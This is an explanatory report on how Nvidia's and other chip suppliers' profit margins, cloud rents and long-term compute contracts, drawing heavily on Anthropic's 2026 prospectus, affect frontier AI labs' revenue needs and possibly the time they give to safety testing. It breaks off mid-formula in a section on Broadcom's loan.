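# How AI chip suppliers' profit margins affect frontier labs' pressure to commercialize quickly

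## How AI labs pay for computing power, and why the bill creates pressure to earn

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, spend more on computing power than on anything else. This computing power comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. The research organization Epoch AI found in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers. Much of the rent becomes profit for those providers and for the companies that design the chips, above all Nvidia.

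Chip suppliers' profits may matter for safety. A lab with a large computing bill has to earn money to pay it, and one way to earn more is to release a better model soon. Testing a model for dangerous behavior takes time, staff and compute that could go into the product instead. High chip prices might therefore push labs to test less, and lower prices might ease that pressure.

### Where a dollar of compute spending goes

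When a lab rents Nvidia chips from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, part of its payment goes to Nvidia and the provider keeps part as profit. The provider also has to pay for networking switches, ordinary processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, land, buildings and operations, all of which Epoch AI leaves out of its estimates of chip costs. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data center customers. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, divides this into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies, and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises.

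Nvidia designs its chips, but other companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and packages them with stacks of fast memory from specialist memory makers. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one chip. Memory costs $2,900, packaging $1,100 and the logic dies $900. Failures add about $1,000, because nobody can recover the dies and memory inside a package that fails its test. The B200 sells for a reported $30,000 to $40,000. At $35,000, about 18 cents of each dollar go to producing the chip, including 8 cents for memory, and Nvidia keeps the other 82.

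Those 82 cents are Nvidia's gross margin on the chip. Gross margin is the share of a sale left after the direct cost of producing the goods. At a 75% margin, a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100, and at a 50% margin it sells for $50. Nvidia's margin across everything it sells was 74.8% in the October quarter, probably lower than the B200 figure because Nvidia sells most of its chips inside servers and racks, whose other parts have lower margins. Nvidia pays its engineers and programmers out of the gross margin, so not all of it is profit in the ordinary sense. The B200 estimate is rough because memory prices vary from contract to contract and Epoch AI had to infer packaging costs from TSMC's revenue.

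Labs spend some of their computing budgets renting AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. A lab that uses these chips pays no margin to Nvidia, but Google and Amazon decide how much of the saving to pass on.

### What a lab owes, and when

The price of compute is only half of what matters for a lab's finances. The other half is whether the lab can stop paying.

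Renting chips by the hour gives a lab the most freedom. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for one of Nvidia's older H800 chips. At $2.00, ten thousand of them cost $14.4 million for thirty days, after which the lab owes nothing more. But a lab that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can't count on finding them available when it needs them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data center.

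The big labs sign contracts that run for years, many of them take-or-pay, meaning the lab pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Anthropic alone has committed at least $475 billion to cloud compute, much of it on such terms, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Some long contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic pays Elon Musk's company SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs until May 2029, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to the investment site inter.capital. The exit clause reduces the amount Anthropic cannot avoid paying from up to $45 billion to about $4 billion, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips away on the same notice.

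A lab can also lease computers for a fixed term, while partners find the land, power and buildings and run the data center. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has begun to do this, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. Such a lease works much like a loan, since the lab owes the rent however busy the chips are.

A company that owns its chips pays for them upfront and bears the loss if they sit idle or become outdated. Google, Meta and SpaceX own chips, and their AI labs use the parent company's machines. An owner can reduce the risk by renting capacity to others, which a tenant may not be able to do. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google.

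Chip suppliers often finance their customers' purchases. A chip maker might lend a lab $10 billion, which the lab then spends on that company's chips. The supplier can also buy shares in the lab or let it pay later. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Part of the suppliers' margin thus flows back to the labs. A loan only postpones the lab's need for cash, while buying shares removes it and gives the supplier a stake in the lab's growth.

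### Research, training and inference

Labs use compute for inference, training and research, which bring in money at very different times. Inference means running a finished model for users, and customers pay for it by usage or by subscription. Training produces a model that earns nothing until the lab releases it, typically some months later. In research, labs run experiments to find out which ideas are worth building into a model. Many of these experiments produce nothing useful, and the rest earn money only through a later model.

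AI labs spend much of their computing budget on research. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth of it going to the final training runs of the models it released. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and everything else. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research and development. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, so about four fifths of that spending had yet to produce anything to sell.

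A lab can make a profit on every customer and still run out of money, because training compute can cost more than that profit. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion with a gross margin of 40%, which means that inference cost $2.7 billion and left $1.8 billion. Training compute, which gross margin does not count, cost $4.1 billion.

Amodei gave Patel a simplified example of the same thing, in which "each model makes money, but the company loses money." A model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But in that same year, the lab spends $10 billion training the next model. The lab takes in $4 billion and spends $11 billion that year, so its cash burn, the amount it spends beyond what its business brings in, is $7 billion.

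Labs tend to report their income as annualized revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. A lab that earned $1 billion in June has annualized revenue of $12 billion, even if it took in only $3 billion in the first half of the year. The gap between the two figures is large for a company that grows tenfold a year, and the company has to pay its bills from the cash it has received.

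A lab chooses how much compute to buy before it knows its revenue. In Amodei's example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of it serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains new models. Ignoring salaries and other costs, the lab makes $50 billion. If customers needed only $30 billion worth of compute, revenue at the same prices would fall to $90 billion and the lab would lose $10 billion. It could use the idle machines for research and might get a stronger model, but that wouldn't cover this year's bill. Amodei said that a lab that bought $1 trillion of compute for a year and earned $800 billion would go bankrupt, and that no hedge could save it.

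### From supplier margins to safety effort

The argument that chip profits make AI less safe runs through five links:

1. High supplier margins raise the price of compute.
2. The higher price raises the lab's bill.
3. The larger bill raises the revenue that the lab needs.
4. The need for revenue shortens the time to the next release.
5. The shorter time reduces safety effort, meaning the time, staff and compute that the lab spends on testing its models and making them safer.

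Amodei's imaginary lab shows how the first three could work. If its suppliers accepted lower margins and charged $70 billion for the same capacity, the lab would make $20 billion on revenue of $90 billion instead of losing $10 billion. It could then afford to wait. But this calculation assumes nothing else changes, and in practice each link can fail.

The prices labs pay do not necessarily follow Nvidia's margins. When chips are scarce and labs bid against each other, a cut in Nvidia's price may only increase the profit of the cloud provider that rents the chips out. Suppliers' costs also affect prices. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of the main chip designers' component spending between early 2024 and late 2025. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing,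 and the company expects its margin to slip to 71 or 72% in the following quarter. A lab could therefore pay more for chips even as Nvidia's margin falls.

A lab's computing bill depends on how much compute it buys as well as the price. If the price falls 20% and the lab buys 50% more compute in response, its bill rises 20%.

A larger bill doesn't always require more revenue soon, because investors and suppliers may cover it for a while, as they have been willing to do so far. A case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the growth of frontier compute. But investors want to see customers. Amodei told Patel that no lab spends all its compute on training, because a lab without revenue could not raise money or sign compute deals for the following year.

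A lab that needs revenue can raise it without releasing a model early. OpenAI has put advertisements into ChatGPT, and Anthropic has offered businesses lower rates for multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A lab can also move machines from research to inference to sell more use of its current model, which might even delay the next one.

A lab with less time for testing can put more people and compute on its tests, or run them during training. Whether that makes up for the lost weeks depends on the test, since some problems appear only after long use. A shortage of money could also affect safety without changing the release schedule. Safety researchers use the same accelerators that could be serving customers, so a lab short of cash might cut their share.

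### Need for cash and rivalry

Labs may hurry because they need money to survive, or because they want to stay ahead of other labs. These motives are easy to confuse, partly because the people who run labs describe both in terms of survival. Amodei spoke to Patel of the "pressure to survive economically" while keeping the company's values. That sounds like a shortage of cash, yet Anthropic announced that same month that it had raised $30 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, cites an earlier remark about competitors, that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

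By October Anthropic had far more money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion on hand, and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has reason to hurry even when its bills are paid. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, much more than its cash, so a long stall in growth could make it need money again.

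Cheaper chips would help a lab that is short of cash, provided it kept the savings, but would do much less for a lab that fears its rivals. The rivals would get the same discount and could spend it on more compute. Amodei asked whether spending a trillion dollars a year on compute would bring much more than spending $300 billion, and Patel replied that it would if a competitor was spending a trillion.

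Rivalry can also create a need for cash. Patel argued that a lab that stopped training new models would stay profitable for only about two months, until its customers left for a better model. The two motives are therefore hard to separate within a single company, so it is more useful to compare companies. Google DeepMind's parent company has a large income from other businesses, so if DeepMind rushes to commercialize, rivalry is a more likely reason than need for cash. If a lab sped up as its money ran low, while its competitors released nothing new, need for cash would be the better explanation. Even rich parent companies have less cash to spare than they did. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

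## Supplier accounts: how much of a compute bill is profit

Nvidia's accounts show more about the profit in AI computing than any other supplier's, because Nvidia sells little else. In the quarter ended October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) attributes about 93% of that to data centers. Production costs took about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue, leaving a gross margin of 74.8%. Research, sales and administration took another 8 cents. The remaining 67 cents were operating profit, which totaled $77.5 billion in Nvidia's published results.

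Nvidia spends little of its gross margin on engineers and programmers. Nvidia (2026) reported spending $7.1 billion on research and development, including software, in the July quarter, or about 7 cents per dollar of revenue.

### From margin to price

A gross margin fixes the ratio between price and cost. If *m* is the margin, then *m* = (price − cost) / price, which rearranges to:

price = cost / (1 − *m*)

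At a 75% gross margin the price is four times the cost, and at 50% it is twice the cost, so a fall from 75% to 50% halves the price if costs stay the same. Nvidia could survive a 50% margin, because with the same sales volume and costs as in the October quarter, it would still keep about a third of its revenue as operating profit.

The same drop in margin lowers the price more when the margin starts high. A fall from 85% to 75% cuts the price by 40%, while a fall from 35% to 25% cuts it by only 13%. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make and sells for about $35,000. Reducing the margin on that chip to 50% would lower its price to $12,800, a 63% cut, which is larger than one would calculate from the company-wide margin.

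The formula also puts Nvidia's recent history in terms of price:

| Quarter ending | Gross margin | Price as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 64.6% | 2.8 |
| April 2024 | 78.4% | 4.6 |
| October 2024 | 74.6% | 3.9 |
| July 2025 | 72.4% | 3.6 |
| October 2025 | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| July 2026 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| October 2026 | 74.8% | 4.0 |
| January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% | 3.4–3.6 |

The jump after April 2023 came with the H100, which AI companies rushed to buy after the success of ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* put the margin on the H100 alone above 85% and said buyers had to take whatever Nvidia offered. Nvidia's overall margin then slipped as it moved to Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200, which it sells mostly as complete systems. S&P Global reported that the company expected a margin in the mid-70s once Blackwell production was fully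 under way, with no sign of a return to the high 70s. In the three months to April 2025, which the table omits, the margin fell to about 60% because Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion on H20 chips, which it had designed for China and could no longer sell there. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 71%.

Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew about sixteenfold from $7.2 billion over these three and a half years, while its margin rose by ten points. Most of its profit growth came from selling more at a similar markup.

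### Why the margin is about to fall

For the quarter that ends in January 2027, Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, and a gross margin of 71 to 72%. The quarter has an extra week, according to the press release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, attributed the lower margin to the price of memory, which had risen more than Nvidia expected and was "headed even higher into next year," according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of her call with analysts. She added that the AI boom had caused much of the memory shortage.

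This was a retreat from late 2025, when, according to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, Nvidia still aimed to hold its margin in the mid-70s through the next fiscal year despite more expensive memory. Kress now expects 72 to 73% for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, after price increases take effect early in that year.

None of this makes chips cheaper for labs. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have been told of price increases on AI servers, in some cases above 15%. If a server that sold for $100 at a 75% margin now sells for $115 at 72.5%, the supplier's cost has risen from $25 to about $32 and its gross profit from $75 to about $83. Over half of the $15 increase is extra profit, even though the margin is lower.

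Nvidia has also made large commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity from its own suppliers. These rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. By the end of October they had reached $390 billion, more than three years of Nvidia's production costs at that quarter's rate. In July almost all of the money was due by January 2029, but *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports Kress saying in November that some supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

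These commitments could raise or lower chip prices. They secure memory that rival chip makers might otherwise buy, which protects Nvidia's margin while memory is scarce. If demand weakened, Nvidia would still have to pay for the components, which would give it a strong reason to cut prices to sell the chips.

### The parts of an accelerator-hour

Chips are only part of what a lab rents. On the August call Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $60 billion, up from perhaps $30 billion five years earlier. Nvidia can sell about $40 billion of equipment into that data center with its newest platform, Vera Rubin, compared with about $18 billion with Hopper, the generation of the H100. So most of the increase in the cost of a data center has gone to Nvidia.

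The $40 billion is for a customer who buys everything Nvidia offers, including networking equipment and ordinary processors as well as accelerators, so the typical share of the cost is probably below two thirds. A site in Ohio that OpenAI will use provides a rough check. Nvidia expects each generation of equipment there to include about 1.5 million accelerators and bring in $150 to $200 billion. If those figures are for the first 4.25 gigawatts, each gigawatt holds about 350,000 accelerators and costs $35 to $47 billion to equip.

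Turning these sums into an hourly cost takes several assumptions. Suppose that Nvidia's equipment lasts five years and that the other $20 billion goes into buildings, cooling and power equipment that last fifteen. Electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machines never stand idle, and the cloud provider earns a gross margin of 25%. Networking makes up 16% of what Nvidia sells, as it did of its data center revenue in the October quarter of 2025. One accelerator-hour then costs a lab about $4.29:

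| Part of the price | Dollars per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | 2.18 | 51% |
| Networking | 0.41 | 10% |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 0.43 | 10% |
| Electricity | 0.20 | 5% |
| Cloud provider's gross margin | 1.07 | 25% |

Nvidia's equipment accounts for $2.59 of the bill, or 60%. At a 75% margin, $1.94 of that is Nvidia's gross profit. Nvidia's gross profit and the provider's $1.07 gross profit together make up about 70 cents of every dollar the lab pays. The provider still has to pay interest and overheads out of its share.

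Nvidia's 60% share of the bill depends much more on the provider's margin than on how long the equipment lasts. The share is 63% if the machines last four years and 58% if they last six. It drops to 40% if the provider's margin is 50%, and rises to 72% if the margin is 10%.

Reported provider margins span nearly that whole range. Amazon's cloud division had an operating margin of about 35% across all its services in the third quarter of 2025. Around the same time, *The Information*, a technology news site, reported from internal documents that Oracle had earned a gross margin of about 14% from renting out Nvidia chips. Rents have risen since then, and providers kept the increase on machines they had already bought.

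### What a lab would save

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute, and 60% of that pays for Nvidia's equipment. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50% and its costs stayed the same, the price of the equipment would halve. The lab would then spend $3 billion on the equipment instead of $6 billion, and its total bill would fall by 30%.

The saving rises by $500 million for every ten percentage points added to the equipment's share of the bill, from $2 billion at 40% to $4 billion at 80%. The lab in the example would save much less, about $740 million, if Nvidia lowered its prices only enough to cut its margin from 75% to 71.5%. The fall that Nvidia forecasts comes from higher memory costs rather than lower prices, so it would save the lab nothing.

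All of these figures assume that the cloud provider passes on exactly what it saves. A provider could do something else:

| What the provider does when its equipment costs half as much | Lab's saving on a $10 billion bill |
|---|---|
| Keeps its rents unchanged | Nothing |
| Keeps the same profit in dollars | $3 billion |
| Keeps the same percentage margin | $4 billion |

The last row is higher because, at a fixed percentage margin, the provider's price changes by more than its costs do. In the hourly example, the provider's costs drop by $1.30, from $3.22 to $1.92. At a 25% margin, its price drops by $1.73, from $4.29 to $2.56.

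Which of the three happens depends on how scarce compute is. Kress said in August that customers' forecasts implied Nvidia's sales would double in the next fiscal year, but that suppliers could support growth of only about 70%. She raised the 70% figure to 75% in November. While that shortage lasts, the outcome in the first row is the most likely. If supply caught up with demand, competition between providers would make the other two more likely.

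The saving would also take time to reach labs, because a lab that has signed a five-year contract at a fixed rent gains nothing from cheaper chips until it signs a new one.

### Margins on top of margins

Nvidia's suppliers also earn profits, which are part of Nvidia's costs. TSMC reported a gross margin of 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter SK Hynix, a leading maker of the fast memory used in AI chips, had an operating margin of 47%, before much of the recent rise in memory prices.

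These margins compound along the B200's supply chain. If TSMC and the memory makers each earn a gross margin of 60%, the $6,400 that Nvidia spends on the chip contains only about $2,900 of underlying cost. Nvidia sells the chip for $35,000. To earn a 25% margin, a cloud provider must then collect about $46,700 in rent over the chip's life, or sixteen times the underlying cost, before charging for buildings or electricity.

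Nvidia's own margin accounts for most of the gap. If memory makers accepted a 50% margin instead of 60%, the memory in a B200 would cost Nvidia $580 less, which is under 2% of the chip's price. Nvidia's customers would save $580 if Nvidia passed on only that saving, or about $3,200 if it kept its percentage margin constant. More competition among memory makers would save a lab far less than more competition for Nvidia.

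Memory makes up a growing share of component costs. Tech Jacks Solutions, using Epoch AI's data, reports that spending on AI chip components rose by $30 billion between 2024 and 2025, and that memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

Nvidia has begun to collect part of the cloud providers' margin. In an arrangement Kress described in August, Nvidia guarantees a smaller cloud company a minimum income on some of its capacity, so that banks will lend the company money to build. In return, Nvidia takes a share of any rent above that minimum. "We get paid twice," Kress said, once for the hardware and again through the rent. By July, Nvidia had committed $36 billion under such agreements. If these agreements spread, Nvidia's hardware margin will understate what it earns from a lab's compute bill. Providers that share rent with Nvidia also gain less from raising prices.

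### Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD

*Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs*, from Live in the Future, counts eight companies designing their own chips to avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Outsiders know much less about the margins on competing chips because their sellers report that income together with income from other business.

Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture and earns a margin on them. Broadcom's semiconductor division had a gross margin of about two thirds in 2025, and the company has warned investors that a growing share of AI sales would lower its overall margin. Its margin on TPUs is therefore probably below two thirds, though Broadcom does not publish it. If a TPU cost as much to make as a B200 and Broadcom earned a 60% margin, Google would pay $16,000 for it, less than half the price of the Nvidia chip.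 Google does not disclose what it earns by renting the chip out.

Amazon designs Trainium in its own chip division and also publishes no margin for it. When it launched Trainium2, it advertised 30 to 40% better performance for the price than Amazon's Nvidia machines of the time. That comparison uses the prices customers pay, so it doesn't show whether Amazon accepts less profit to attract them or has lower costs.

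Like Nvidia, AMD sells accelerators to anyone. It reported a gross margin of 52% for the third quarter of 2025. That figure also covers processors for personal computers and servers, and AMD's managers have said the accelerators earn a lower margin than the company's average. AMD's prices are about twice its costs, close to the 50% case in the savings example. Buyers have still not abandoned Nvidia. A chip with a lower markup can be more expensive to use if it does less work per hour or if a lab's engineers must spend months adapting their software to it.

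Huang made a version of this argument in August, after Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing their own chips. Huang replied that many such chips only run inference in a single cloud, whereas Nvidia's can do every kind of AI work anywhere. A machine that many customers can use is also easier to rent to another customer if a lab stops paying, so banks should lend against it on better terms. Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point about lending is plausible. If a lab switches to cheaper chips, higher interest payments might offset part of the saving.

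### The price a lab really pays

Nvidia's accounts give averages across all customers, while the prices individual buyers negotiate are private. Nvidia said on its November call that it charges customers the same prices and gives chips first to those whose sites and funding are ready (translated in 东方财富网, *英伟达财报电话会*, 2026). A lab can still effectively pay less if Nvidia buys its shares, and by August Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs.

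According to 东方财富网, the main frontier labs will provide about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue this year. If Nvidia cut its prices for everyone, most of the benefit would go to other customers, some of whom would bid against the labs for the same machines.

Supplier accounts also record dollars, not how much computing those dollars buy. Kress said that Vera Rubin produces AI output at one thirty-fifth of the cost of the previous generation. That is a supplier's figure and probably reflects a favorable workload, but even a much smaller gain would reduce a lab's costs more than any plausible change in margin. If a lab needed a fixed amount of computing, its bill would fall sharply with each new generation of chips, whatever Nvidia earned on them. Labs' bills have grown anyway because they buy far more computing each year. The $3 billion saving likewise lasts only if the lab does not spend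 it on more chips.

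## A securities filing: Anthropic's compute contracts and its need for revenue

Anthropic published a prospectus for its initial public offering on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and November 10. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Companies that list shares in the United States must disclose their finances and main contracts, so outsiders can now see what one frontier lab has agreed to pay for compute, when it must pay, and who is lending it the money.

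### Revenue and the compute bill

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the revenue and operating results below, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports the third-quarter compute bill. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

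| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

In late 2025, each dollar spent on compute brought in about 70 cents of revenue. That figure has risen a lot since then, but it fell partway back in the third quarter, when compute spending grew 77% and revenue grew 47%.

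These ratios count all of Anthropic's compute, including what it uses for research. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research is probably too high as a measure of compute, and may include salaries and other costs. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the compute bill for the whole half-year at $8.9 billion, with less than a third used to serve customers. This lower total fits the later accounts better. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) reports that nine-month compute costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the third quarter leaves $8.9 billion for the first half. If Downing's total is right, research took nearly three quarters of the compute bill.

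Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, but that figure is a poor measure of its need for cash. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) attributes $94 billion of the loss to an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules, although it paid out no cash. Its cash flow in the first half was positive despite a net loss of about $81 billion.

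### The price of renting at short notice

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and to $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments. This short-term capacity made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, and Anthropic wrote that it costs "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

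It did not give the size of the premium, but if short-term compute cost only 13% more than long-term compute, the difference would have been about $575 million, slightly more than the operating loss. At a 50% premium, it would have been $1.7 billion. Suppliers' pricing can therefore turn a lab's profit into a loss within a quarter, at least when the lab has underestimated how much capacity it needs.

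The premium gives a lab a strong reason to sign long contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic expects its leased data centers to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. This would lower the price of each hour of computing, but Anthropic would owe the contract payments even if its customers left. High rents can therefore add to the pressure to commercialize even after they have fallen, because labs have signed long contracts to avoid them.

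### What each total includes

Press reports in October put Anthropic's future compute commitments at anywhere from $475 billion to $800 billion. The reporters were adding up different contracts.

Kahn's $475 billion covers computing that Anthropic will buy from cloud providers. It includes $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and the rest goes to smaller providers such as Nscale and Lambda. The $389.9 billion is the sum of the minimum payments to the first three companies and the most that Anthropic could pay SpaceX, so it includes some money that Anthropic may not have to spend.

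Forlini used a different calculation and got $542 billion to $567 billion. That is $417 billion for contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and run for one to twenty years, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Sean identifies the later capacity as additional TPUs from Google, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations.

Kahn's higher figure of up to $750 billion also includes chip leases. It matches the sum of the $475 billion, the $125.2 billion lease and the top estimate for the extra Google capacity. Downing and Mowshowitz both put the total at about $800 billion.

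Anthropic then published its own total for purchase commitments and leases, almost all of them for compute. It was $895.4 billion on November 2 and $900.9 billion on November 10. The second figure appears in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) together with a rough schedule:

| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
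| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

So the bills rise sharply after the first year and probably peak before 2031. The average for the final period is low because the contracts expire one by one, and Anthropic will presumably sign others to replace them.

### What Anthropic can cancel

The largest contracts differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them. Sean gives the terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the terms for SpaceX.

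| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic could avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
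| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |
| Chip lease | $125.2 billion plus interest | Five years | Default could make much of the rent due at once |

About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in contracts is conditional or can be canceled. Some of that amount depends on whether a supplier can obtain financing, buildings or permits. The other $680 billion, roughly three quarters of the total, is neither conditional nor open to cancellation. The conditional contracts would give Anthropic almost no relief in the near term, since Cape Fear Advisors expects only $4.3 billion of payments under them by September 2027.

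SpaceX is the main exception. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month under two agreements once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic could leave the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. At the full rate, it would pay roughly $9 billion over a 90-day notice period. If SpaceX gave notice before Anthropic's own leased machines arrived, Anthropic would have to find other capacity quickly, at short-term prices.

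A late delivery would have a similar effect. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. Anthropic doesn't pay Microsoft for machines it hasn't received, but if it needs that capacity, it has to rent it elsewhere at a higher price.

The minimum payments to Google and Amazon are set in dollars, which also limits how much Anthropic could save if chips became cheaper. If Google halved its prices, Anthropic could use up to twice as many TPUs for the same money, but would still owe Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033. Lower supplier margins would give Anthropic more compute under those contracts without reducing the revenue it needs to pay for them. A price cut would reduce its bill sooner on short-term rentals. At the third-quarter level of spending, a 30% cut would save $1.5 billion a quarter.

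### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed far less money to Anthropic than it has committed to its suppliers. About 80% of its first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Many can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed for $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered, less than a sixth of what it must pay suppliers in the year starting in October.

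Anthropic said in its prospectus that it must win more customers and "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows" that its commitments require, Kahn reports. It also told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline over time.

Companies must list risks in a prospectus, and doing so helps protect them from lawsuits, so the wording alone is weak evidence that Anthropic's managers feel hurried. The contracts are better evidence, and they support the warning. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. If revenue did not grow, Anthropic would owe all of it to suppliers and have to pay its staff from savings.

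The recent growth could also reverse quickly. In September, customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Most had not committed to keep spending, so they could switch to a rival's better or cheaper model within weeks. Prices are already under some pressure. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

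If Anthropic stopped half its experiments in a bad year, it would still owe rent on the idle chips. This makes research compute hard to cut, even though it accounts for most of the bill and doesn't serve current customers. Once a lab has paid for a machine, serving an extra customer costs little more, so a lab with idle capacity gains from almost any sale. It might therefore cut prices or add products even when it was in no danger of running out of money.

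### Broadcom's loan

The terms of Anthropic's supplier financing affect when it needs revenue. The largest such financing is a loan of up to $42 billion from Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the loan works.

An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom and owes rent every quarter. Anthropic can cover some of that rent by giving Broadcom a note, a promise to pay later, instead of cash. It can use the notes only for this rent and receives no cash from them. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount available, the notes would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease.

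The notes carry interest of 9% a year. Anthropic does not pay the interest in cash either, since each quarter's interest is added to the debt and earns interest in turn. After *n* quarters a note has grown to:
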